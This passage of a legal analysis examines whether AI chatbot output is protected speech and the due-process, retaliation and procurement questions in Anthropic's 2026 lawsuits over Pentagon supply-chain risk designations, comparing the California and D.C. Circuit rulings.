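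### Whether chatbot output is speech

Most rulings on chatbot output come from lawsuits by people who say a chatbot harmed them. FIRE treats these suits as a speech issue because a court regulates speech when it orders a company to pay damages for what it published. It cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 such suits against AI developers.

The most cited ruling followed the suicide of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case continue, writing that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" (quoted in Courthouse News). Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* overstates the ruling in its title, but its text explains that she left the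 issue open at that stage and let the company assert its users' right to receive the output. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her order.

In two defamation cases over AI output, the judges did not have to decide whether the output was the company's own speech. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an embezzler. She applied the ordinary rules for false statements about public figures, which the Supreme Court drew from the First Amendment. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's claim that Google's AI had falsely told users he was a criminal, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026). A company that calls its model's answers its own expression when officials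 regulate them will find it harder to disown those answers when someone sues for libel.

More rulings may come soon. A widow argues that free speech can't shield OpenAI in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, where she says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In late November, OpenAI was still asking a federal court to dismiss the claims over that shooting (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

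In the Character.AI case, TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued that AI output is not speech because a statistical process generates it without human intent. Dobson Santiago (2026), in *The Listener's First Amendment*, answers that the reader has rights whether or not the machine does. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only to Americans who asked for it. The readers won on the basis of their own rights, although the foreign governments that sent the material had doubtful claims.

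Listeners' right to receive information is a good argument against a ban on a chatbot, but it does little for a developer resisting an order to retrain its model without refusals for military use. Removing the refusals would give the military's analysts more information, and civilian users would still have the original version. The developer therefore has to show that it is a speaker itself.

### Compelled speech

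The government may not force people to express views they reject. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that schools could not make pupils salute the flag. In 303 Creative v. Elenis (2023) it held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. In *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026), five groups supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon argued that making Claude express ideas its developer rejects is also compelled speech. They also accused the Pentagon of retaliation, which is a separate claim.

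The government's best reply comes from a 2006 case about law schools that opposed the military's policy on gay service members. Federal law required the schools to admit military recruiters or put their universities' federal funding at risk, and the Court held that a school is not speaking when it hosts job interviews. A developer would answer that recruiters speak their own words, whereas a model's words come from a product the developer trained. The majority in *Moody* held that an editor keeps its protection even if nobody would mistake other people's messages for its own, which undercuts the argument that military users would know Anthropic disapproved.

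Officials may set requirements for the output of the AI tools they use. Barthold concedes that President Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI" might be constitutional, because it covers only models that federal agencies use. But choosing among suppliers is different from forcing a company to become one. Similarly, a minister can tell a hired speechwriter what to write and dismiss one who refuses, but cannot force someone to take the job.

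xAI raised a closely related claim against Colorado, whose law on AI discrimination it says would force changes to the training data and instructions of its model Grok. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that the company called developing a model an "expressive act". The US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. A magistrate judge then protected companies from penalties for the time being, after all the parties asked him to suspend deadlines because legislators might replace the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. That left the speech claim undecided. The department's intervention does not commit it to every argument xAI made, but Anthropic's lawyers would certainly bring it up if the same administration ordered Claude's retraining.

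### How closely a court would look

If a judge finds that an order burdens speech, the result depends heavily on which test applies.

| Test | What the government must show | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it | Rules that target speech because of its content |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and no much greater burden on speech than necessary | Rules that burden speech for other reasons |
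| *Zauderer* test | A reasonable link to a legitimate purpose, and no undue burden | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a product or service |
| Rational basis | A legitimate purpose and a rational means | Rules that do not burden protected speech |

The majority in *Moody* did not choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny, because Texas's aim of balancing speech failed even intermediate scrutiny, the easier test to meet. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to the law that forced TikTok's sale, and the *Junger* court favoured it for code. An order listing the subjects on which a model may no longer refuse requests looks content-based, so it would normally face strict scrutiny.

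FIRE et al. correctly say that national security does not lower the standard, citing Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), but the government won that case. The Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups to settle disputes peacefully, and it gave considerable weight to officials' judgement about the danger. A judge could apply a demanding test to an order for a military model and still trust the Pentagon's account of why it needs the model.

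Disclosure rules face a much easier test. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that information, reasoning that a seller has little interest in withholding plain facts about its own service. Ohio's purpose was to prevent deception, but most appeals courts have accepted other purposes, such as public health.

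In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the Court limited that rule. California had required pregnancy centres that oppose abortion to post a notice about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. Five justices refused to apply the lenient test for compelled disclosures, because the notice concerned the state's services instead of the centres' own and abortion is a controversial subject. They did not question the legality of familiar health warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products.

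A duty to publish a model's score on a hacking test would probably pass under *Zauderer* if the test were sound, but a duty to announce that the model endangers democracy would not, because that is a contested opinion. Many AI rules fall in between. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and extremism, because the reports would force them to take positions on disputed subjects. A rule requiring developers to explain how their models treat political extremism would have the same problem. The testing order requires no public statement, so a developer has little to gain from a speech claim against it.

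### The retraining order

If the Pentagon ordered Anthropic to train a military copy of Claude until it no longer refused requests about surveillance and weapons, Anthropic would say that officials had picked out the few subjects its model declines, which is the kind of exclusion the *Moody* majority protected. If the judge applied strict scrutiny, the government could easily show a compelling interest in national defence but would struggle to show that it had no alternative. In February Rozenshtein noted reports that other leading developers had accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work and that xAI had accepted them for classified work. Unless the Pentagon could prove that those developers' models were not good enough, it could buy from them and would not need to force Anthropic to retrain Claude.

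Government lawyers would try to avoid that test by calling refusals a technical setting in a tool that the public never sees. Anthropic's explanation partly supports this argument on weapons. According to the court declarations that FIRE et al. quote, the company restricted autonomous weapons because current models cannot carry out such operations reliably, and restricted surveillance because misuse could seriously infringe Americans' rights. The concern about reliability resembles an engineer's judgement, which governments override whenever they set product standards. Anthropic has a better speech claim for its refusals on surveillance, because a view about rights is much closer to the opinions that the First Amendment exists to protect.

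The official's stated reason for an order could also decide the case. When Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that he was dropping Anthropic, he complained of its ideology and wanted a "more patriotic service". An order with that history would look like an attempt to change the values a model conveys, and it would fail even intermediate scrutiny, which requires a purpose unrelated to suppressing expression. An order justified only by a memorandum about failed missions would stand a better chance.

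A judge who had to decide would probably give some protection to refusals that a developer had deliberately written down and trained. This prediction is very uncertain because four justices in *Moody* raised doubts about AI, and one of them was in the majority. An order to retrain the public version would be easier to defeat, because millions of readers could object that the government was altering what they read.

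### Dropping the contract terms

The unrestricted-use order leaves the model unchanged, so the developer has a much weaker speech claim. A usage restriction is a customer's promise about its own conduct, and cancelling it does not change the model's answers. Legislatures often override contract terms, for example by forbidding landlords to evict tenants without notice, and such laws are not generally seen as compelling speech. FIRE et al. argue that Anthropic's usage policy expresses its values and reinforces Claude's training. That is true, but most business decisions reflect somebody's values, and courts do not treat a refusal to sell as speech for that reason alone. A developer would keep its right to criticise the Pentagon, as the law schools kept theirs to criticise the recruiters. An order that also barred that criticism would plainly restrict speech.

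Filters on users' requests are a harder case. If staff have decided which subjects a filter should block, an order to switch it off resembles the Texas law, which stopped platforms from removing posts they disliked. If staff have only told another AI model to block anything "harmful", the developer faces Justice Barrett's question about who made the choice. A developer could better defend its filters in court if it had written down what they are meant to exclude and why.

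### Orders not to publish

Courts are most hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that prevent publication instead of punishing it afterwards. In June 1971 the New York Times began printing extracts from a leaked secret Pentagon history of the Vietnam War. On 15 June the government obtained a temporary order stopping the newspaper from publishing more. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a restraint. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, wanted proof that disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation. Several justices in the majority also stressed that Congress had not authorised such an order.

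In United States v. Progressive (1979), the government won an injunction stopping The Progressive, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's author, Howard Morland, said he had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers case on two main grounds: the article contained technical information that might help a country build the bomb, and the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed the government to seek an injunction. While the appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, so no higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning.

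A research finding, such as a paper describing a new way to break a widely used cipher, is clearly speech. To suppress it, the government would need strong evidence of grave and immediate harm, and preferably a statute like the one Warren relied on. No such statute covers AI research in general. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials keep an invention secret, but it works through the patent system and does not cover a researcher who only posts a paper. An order that lasted only until engineers had repaired the affected systems would be easier to defend than an indefinite one. A developer may also have given up some of its freedom by contract. In Snepp v. United States (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review, and a company that signs a secrecy agreement in return for classified briefings could face a similar claim. An official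 request for silence, as opposed to an order, raises the separate problem of informal pressure.

The government would have a better case for an order against publishing weights than for one against publishing a paper. Nobody can recall weights once strangers have downloaded them, and the weights can be run to do the dangerous work itself, while a paper only explains how to do it. Under the reasoning in *Junger*, a court might well apply intermediate scrutiny. The government's case would weaken if a rival had already released a comparable model, because the order would then achieve as little as the one against The Progressive.

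Licensing creates a further legal risk for officials. Since *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court has required systems for approving speech in advance to provide a quick decision and prompt access to a judge. It has also struck down licensing schemes that let officials refuse for any reason. The *Bernstein* panel found the encryption rules defective on these grounds. The June letter restricting Anthropic's models had no published criteria, and the Cato Institute warns that a president could use such a power against a company he considers "too woke". A licence requirement of that kind is probably unconstitutional if providing access to a model is speech. If it is only a service, the licensing cases do not apply, and the government has to justify the order only under the export statute.

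American users cut off by such an order could bring their own claim under *Lamont*. They would have to prove only that the government had kept them from information they wanted to receive, not that the developer was a speaker.

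## Measures aimed at a single company

Judges distrust licensing schemes without criteria because officials can use them to block companies they dislike. Other rules apply whenever the government singles out one company, whichever power it uses. Officials must usually hear the company before acting against it, and they may not punish it for what it has said. Congress may not punish it by statute, and the government may not use a federal contract to control everything the company does outside the contracted work. Anthropic relied on several of these rules in two lawsuits against the Pentagon in 2026, winning in California in August and losing in Washington in September.

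### Notice and a chance to answer

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking away liberty or property "without due process of law". For a company, this usually means that officials must explain what they plan to do and let it reply before they act.

In 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought several wind-farm projects in Oregon, near a Navy training range. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers, investigated, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. In Ralls v. CFIUS (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government had denied the company due process because officials had not shown it the unclassified evidence or let it respond to that evidence.

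Ralls already owned the projects, so it had property to lose. A company that loses only the chance of government work must instead meet the "stigma plus" test by showing that officials damaged its reputation and also removed a legal right, such as the right to compete for contracts. On 18 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit applied this test to Hesai, a company the Pentagon had put on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The court held that, without a specific reason for urgency, the Pentagon should have disclosed its unclassified evidence and accepted a written reply. Nine days later, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on that decision in her final ruling for Anthropic, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

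A company that wins on due process grounds often gets only a new decision by the same officials. The D.C. Circuit did not review Obama's reasons for the Ralls order, because Congress had barred courts from doing so. The court also left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon reconsidered.

A developer that received an export letter like the one of June 2026 could still bring a due process claim, even though Congress has exempted export decisions from ordinary review. The Commerce Department would answer that warning the company first gives foreign users time to extract what they can from the model, much as a suspected terrorist group might empty its bank account before a freeze. That risk might excuse acting without warning, but it would not justify omitting reasons from the letter or failing to hear the company promptly afterwards.

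### Laws that name a company

The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that single out a person or group for punishment without a trial. In United States v. Lovett (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the pay of three named federal employees whom a House committee considered subversive. To decide whether a law is a punishment, judges ask whether it resembles the punishments legislatures used in the past, whether it reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment, and whether Congress meant to punish.

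In 2017 Congress banned federal agencies from using products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The D.C. Circuit rejected Kaspersky's claim that the ban was a bill of attainder in 2018. Antivirus software has deep access to the computers it protects, and the court accepted that Congress was trying to protect government networks from Russian interference. It also thought that losing one customer, even a large one, was very different from being barred from a profession.

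A 2018 law went further against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. It barred federal agencies from buying Huawei's equipment and from contracting with companies that relied on it, even if those companies used it only for work unrelated to the government. A federal judge in Texas upheld the law in 2020, reasoning that Congress was deciding how to spend federal money and that Huawei could still sell to private American customers.

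Congress could probably ban agencies from buying a named developer's models if it had evidence of a security risk. Courts would almost certainly strike down a law that fined the developer for refusing the Pentagon's terms. Some measures are harder to classify. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a New York law that stopped the utility Con Edison from passing on the cost of an outage at its nuclear plant to customers, because the law punished the company for past conduct.

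The ban on bills of attainder applies only to legislatures, so Anthropic could not use it against Defense Secretary Hegseth. The company's lawyers had to rely mainly on due process, free speech and the procurement statutes.

### Retaliation and contract conditions

In Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects government contractors, as well as employees, from retaliation for their speech. Keen Umbehr, who hauled rubbish for a county in Kansas, said its commissioners ended his contract because he had publicly criticised them.

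A company that claims retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway. When the government is acting as a buyer, it has some latitude because courts weigh its interest in getting the work done against the contractor's right to speak.

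A separate rule limits the conditions the government may attach to its funding. In Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society (2013), the Supreme Court considered a law that denied federal AIDS funding to groups without a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government could decide what its money paid for but could not require a group to adopt the government's view in all its work.

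This rule gives a developer little protection against a contract term that lets the Pentagon use a model for any lawful purpose, because the term covers the service the Pentagon is buying. The rule would protect the developer more if the Pentagon also required the developer to drop its usage restrictions for hospitals and banks, or barred its executives from publishing essays about autonomous weapons.

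### The "all lawful uses" demand

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to Lin's ruling, Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for military customers, who could use the model to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons when it granted the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. It accepted them again in July 2025, when it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

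In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil. Officials asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December, Amodei exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that surveillance law had not anticipated AI, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

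At the February meeting where Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and said other suppliers had never raised them. He also threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused his terms. That designation is an official finding that a supplier endangers government systems.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before Hegseth's deadline had passed, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any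 commercial activity with Anthropic".

Officials prepared the legal case afterwards. On Monday 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment. Hegseth signed the formal designation papers the next day, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two designations under two statutes

Hegseth used two procurement laws. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either, in September 2025. Congress wrote the older law for the Pentagon and the newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, for agencies across the government.

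| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What is at risk | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
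| Advance notice to the company | Not required by the statute | Required, with time to respond, unless the need is urgent |
| Where a company sues | A federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit only |
| Result for Anthropic | Lin set the designation aside | The court upheld it by two votes to one |

Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

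### The California ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against nearly all of them on 27 August. She held that Congress's concern in the 2010 law was hidden attacks, such as malicious code, not open disagreements about contract terms. She reasoned that if a supplier could become an "adversary" by being stubborn in negotiations, the definition would hardly limit the defence secretary.

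Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or change Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not. Once the Pentagon or a contractor installs a version of Claude on national security systems, the model does not change, and Anthropic can neither see what users ask nor switch it off. The government offered no contrary evidence. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it.

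Hegseth had also skipped steps that the 2010 law and the Pentagon's own rules required. He had to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but in his letters he only asserted that none was available. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth relied on Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

Lin found a due process violation because the government had labelled the company a danger and excluded it from federal work without first giving it a hearing. A hearing could have corrected the mistake about remote access. She found no emergency that justified acting without one.

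She also held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had no authority to forbid military contractors from dealing with the company. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported that ban.

Anthropic argued, relying on the steel seizure case, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by directing agencies to stop using its products. Judge Lin rejected that argument because she thought the company had not shown that a president lacks any power to give agencies such an order. She still barred agencies from carrying out the directive because it was retaliatory and denied Anthropic due process. The Pentagon remained free to end its contracts with the company lawfully and buy from someone else.

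### The Washington ruling

On 25 September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation under the 2018 law. Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to do certain things, and that its good intentions were irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes much of the opinion.

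Katsas also reasoned that even if Anthropic could not remotely access a model already in use, it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon could not keep using AI systems "trapped in amber". He had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law, because "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility in a way that "any person" and "manipulate" do not.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate" covered only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because it followed "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the defence secretary's demands and risking a designation.

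The majority's best evidence is that Congress changed "adversary" to "any person" between 2010 and 2018. Congress also included "extract data", which doesn't necessarily imply malice. But "any person" broadens who can pose a risk without showing that ordinary business conduct counts as one. If any deliberate change to a product is manipulation, Congress had little reason to limit the earlier phrase to functions introduced "maliciously".

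The consequences also favour Henderson's reading. National Law Review points out that under the majority's approach, a software company could be a supply chain risk because it can send out updates or cut off customers who do not pay. Nearly every AI developer trains its models to refuse something, so nearly all could meet the definition. The remaining protection is the requirement that exclusion be necessary and that no less intrusive measure be reasonably available. The majority applied that requirement leniently, accepting that Hegseth could make a "clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining each contractor's use of Claude.

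On due process, the majority held that the Pentagon needed to move quickly and could hear Anthropic afterwards. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, and Hegseth rejected the company's response on 3 June. Katsas therefore treated any failure to give earlier notice as harmless. That is hard to reconcile with the same court's Hesai decision, issued five weeks earlier. The Pentagon had also given itself 180 days to remove Claude, so it could probably have waited a week or two for a reply. The Pentagon's best answer is that a long removal has to start early.

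### Opposite findings on retaliation

Both courts accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but they disagreed about whether it caused the government's response. Katsas found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, and that officials had tolerated its advocacy for years. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised them in public.

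Lin had strong evidence in Michael's own memorandum, where he wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic used the negotiations for "public relations" and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had called the company arrogant and sanctimonious, and Trump had called it "radical left". Anthropic had kept its restrictions for two years without anyone describing it as a security risk.

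The sequence of events partly supports Katsas. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and made the threat depend on the contract term. But Amodei had already published an essay and given an interview about autonomous weapons, and newspapers were reporting the dispute. The timing alone therefore cannot show whether the refusal or the criticism prompted the designation.

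The courts also drew different conclusions from the continuing negotiations. Lin thought Michael's optimistic email showed that he did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur, while the D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon's continued interest in doing business showed that officials were not punishing the company for its views. Both inferences are reasonable, because an official can badly want a product and also want to humble the company that makes it.

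The two judgments are easier to reconcile if the measures are considered separately. The Pentagon would probably have stopped using Claude for some work even if Amodei had refused privately. A private disagreement over two clauses would have been much less likely to lead the government to cut off civilian agencies and forbid military contractors to buy anything from Anthropic. Lin had those wider measures before her, along with the public statements announcing them, while the Washington case concerned the designation under the 2018 law.

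### The buyer's case

The government has broad freedom to choose its suppliers. In Perkins v. Lukens Steel (1940), the Supreme Court refused to let steel companies challenge a wage requirement for federal contracts, reasoning that the government, like a private buyer, can decide whom it deals with and on what terms. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could pick any AI supplier it liked.

The Pentagon also had reasons to worry even if it did not believe Anthropic would commit sabotage. Michael said the company had proposed in December that officials call it in real time if they wanted an exception to its restrictions. A commander cannot plan an operation that depends on calling a supplier who may refuse. According to Bot Mutiny, Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation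 that the company did not object to that use, but officials could still reasonably wonder whether it would object next time.

AI makes the problem worse because a buyer cannot inspect a model as it would a truck, and tests may miss behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions. When the D.C. Circuit heard the case in May, Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Other contractors had also built Claude into products they sold to the military, so ending the Pentagon's direct contracts with Anthropic would not have removed it from those products.

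Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given this uncertainty too little weight. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

These arguments justify replacing Claude in systems where commanders need certainty. They are much weaker grounds for calling the supplier a security risk, since an ordinary contract can require a model that performs specified tasks without calls to the developer. The Pentagon could put the same requirement in its other suppliers' contracts and let them choose a model that meets it. Lin also noted existing rules for keeping excluded companies out of subcontracts. The D.C. Circuit answered that ending Anthropic's contracts on the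 same security grounds would have damaged its reputation just as much. That is true only if officials gave those grounds, and they could have said that they needed different terms without suggesting that Anthropic was dangerous.

### Deference and the timing of relief

Anthropic won emergency relief on 26 March, when Lin's injunction restored the situation that existed before Trump's post, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in the Pentagon's use of AI during an active military conflict. The same three judges, including Henderson, decided the case in September.

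The harm was harder to repair than the word "financial" suggests, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not provide damages. A company that proves an agency acted unlawfully normally cannot recover the sales it lost in the meantime. Anthropic had told Lin that more than a hundred business customers had asked about the measures. The D.C. Circuit later noted that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. Lin had given little weight to the company's growth after March, because her injunction had protected it during that period.

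The D.C. Circuit sped up the case and heard argument in May, but it ruled more than six months after Hegseth's decision, when the 180 days for removing Claude had already run out. A victory in September would have come after many contractors had time to switch, and it would not have obliged any of them to switch back. A developer that expects a similar designation should therefore put most of its early effort into the request for temporary relief, with sworn evidence about lost customers and how its models work on government systems.

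Judges defer most readily to officials' predictions about security. Lin accepted this but wanted some factual basis for the prediction, and she looked for signs that the stated reason was a pretext. Deference should matter much less when a judge interprets a statute. Yet Anthropic lost in Washington largely on the meaning of the word "manipulate". Once the court read it to cover ordinary training, Hegseth needed only a reasonable fear that the company's restrictions might hinder the Pentagon.

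On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in November. If the full court agrees, it would normally set aside the September judgment while it decides the case. Until then, as National Law Review advises, contractors have to treat the designation as binding, whatever Lin decided about the other designation.

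### When refusing to buy becomes compulsion

In an ordinary refusal to buy, the seller loses only one customer's business. The refusal starts to work like an order when the government adds burdens beyond that loss and offers to remove them if the seller changes its conduct. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould (1986), where a state would not buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law. The Court held that the state was regulating those companies' behaviour, although the state described its policy as a purchasing decision. Gould concerned a conflict between state and federal law, so it does not control federal purchasing, but its reasoning is useful.

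By that standard, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings was compulsion. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million, and the company estimated that the combined measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". On that estimate, the threatened loss was at least ten times the value of the agreement, and most of the lost revenue would have come from companies spending their own money. The government was using those companies to put pressure on Anthropic, which raises a separate free-speech problem.

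In his post, Hegseth also came close to directly ordering Anthropic to supply the Pentagon, announcing that the company "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months. Trump had threatened prosecution if the company did not cooperate. Neither cited a law that required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon once its contracts ended. Amodei had already offered to help with the transition, so nobody had to test whether the government could compel the company to continue.

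The narrower designation that survived in Washington bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but not in work for other customers. National Law Review describes uncertainty, however, over shared systems, such as accounting software that runs on Claude and handles both military and civilian business. Some contractors may drop Claude altogether to avoid the risk. A clear official statement that separate commercial work is unaffected would reduce that pressure with almost no loss of security.

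Under the September ruling, the Pentagon can seek unrestricted use without the Defense Production Act by demanding it as a contract term and excluding any developer that refuses. A developer with little defence business could accept exclusion and keep its restrictions, but this would be much harder for one whose models many defence contractors use. A developer's best protection is to settle the military terms before its models spread among the Pentagon's suppliers, and to put in writing how either side can end the agreement.

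## Voluntary agreements made under threat

Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because the Pentagon had issued formal designations. A developer that agrees to an official's request usually has no order to challenge, even if it agreed only because it feared a designation or an export letter. American judges sometimes treat a request as an order, but they developed their test for doing so in free-speech cases about paperback books and gun insurance, and it fits only some of what officials asked of AI developers in 2026.

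### When a request counts as an order

In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to keep objectionable books away from young people. The commission could not ban books or fine anyone, but it sent the paperback distributor Max Silverstein lists of titles it disliked, reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions, and told him that the police had the lists too. Silverstein withdrew the books, and the publishers sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). It accepted that Silverstein was legally "free" to ignore the notices, but held that he had not complied voluntarily, because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" (reprinted in *American Constitutionalism*, Oxford University Press).

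The Supreme Court unanimously reaffirmed that ruling in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo regulated insurers in New York, and the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, had offered its members insurance that broke state law. The NRA alleged that, soon after a school shooting in February 2018, Vullo told executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would be less interested in technical violations elsewhere in their business if they stopped insuring gun groups. The case had not reached trial, so the justices assumed that this account was true. They held that such conduct would violate the First Amendment.

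Judges usually separate persuasion from coercion by considering four factors, none of which is decisive alone: the official's power, the wording of the message, any mention of harmful consequences, and how the recipient took it.

| What judges consider | *Bantam Books* | *Vullo*, as the NRA told it |
|---|---|---|
| The official's power | The commission could only recommend prosecution | Vullo could investigate insurers, bring charges and agree fines |
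| Wording | Notices "phrased virtually as orders" | A private offer, then public letters urging insurers to review their ties to the NRA |
| Consequences | Referral to the attorney general | Action over violations she would otherwise ignore |
| Reaction | The distributor stopped selling the books | Lloyd's stopped insuring the NRA |

An official can coerce a company as effectively by offering to overlook a violation as by threatening to punish it. Some of the pressure on AI developers came as an offer of relief. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick lifted the June export controls, for example, he made the relief depend on Anthropic's continued cooperation.

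Coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, as Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed in a separate opinion. Governments coerce people whenever they enforce the law, so a company must also show that the pressure suppressed or punished speech. A developer could show this fairly easily if officials had pressed it to withhold a research paper. If they had pressed it to open a model for testing, it would need a different argument, such as that the request violated the Fourth Amendment or that no law authorised it.

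The connection between the threat and the request also matters. The violations that Vullo allegedly offered to ignore had nothing to do with the NRA. An official who tells a developer to repair a safeguard or face an export licence requirement is using a power over dangerous exports to deal with a danger. If he threatens the same requirement to get better contract terms for the military, a judge is much more likely to see coercion.

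In 2025 an appeals court dismissed the NRA's claim for damages. It held that Vullo had qualified immunity because the law in 2018 was not clear enough for her to know that she was breaking it. Qualified immunity does not protect officials from a court order to stop, which is what a developer would usually want.

### Proving who caused the harm

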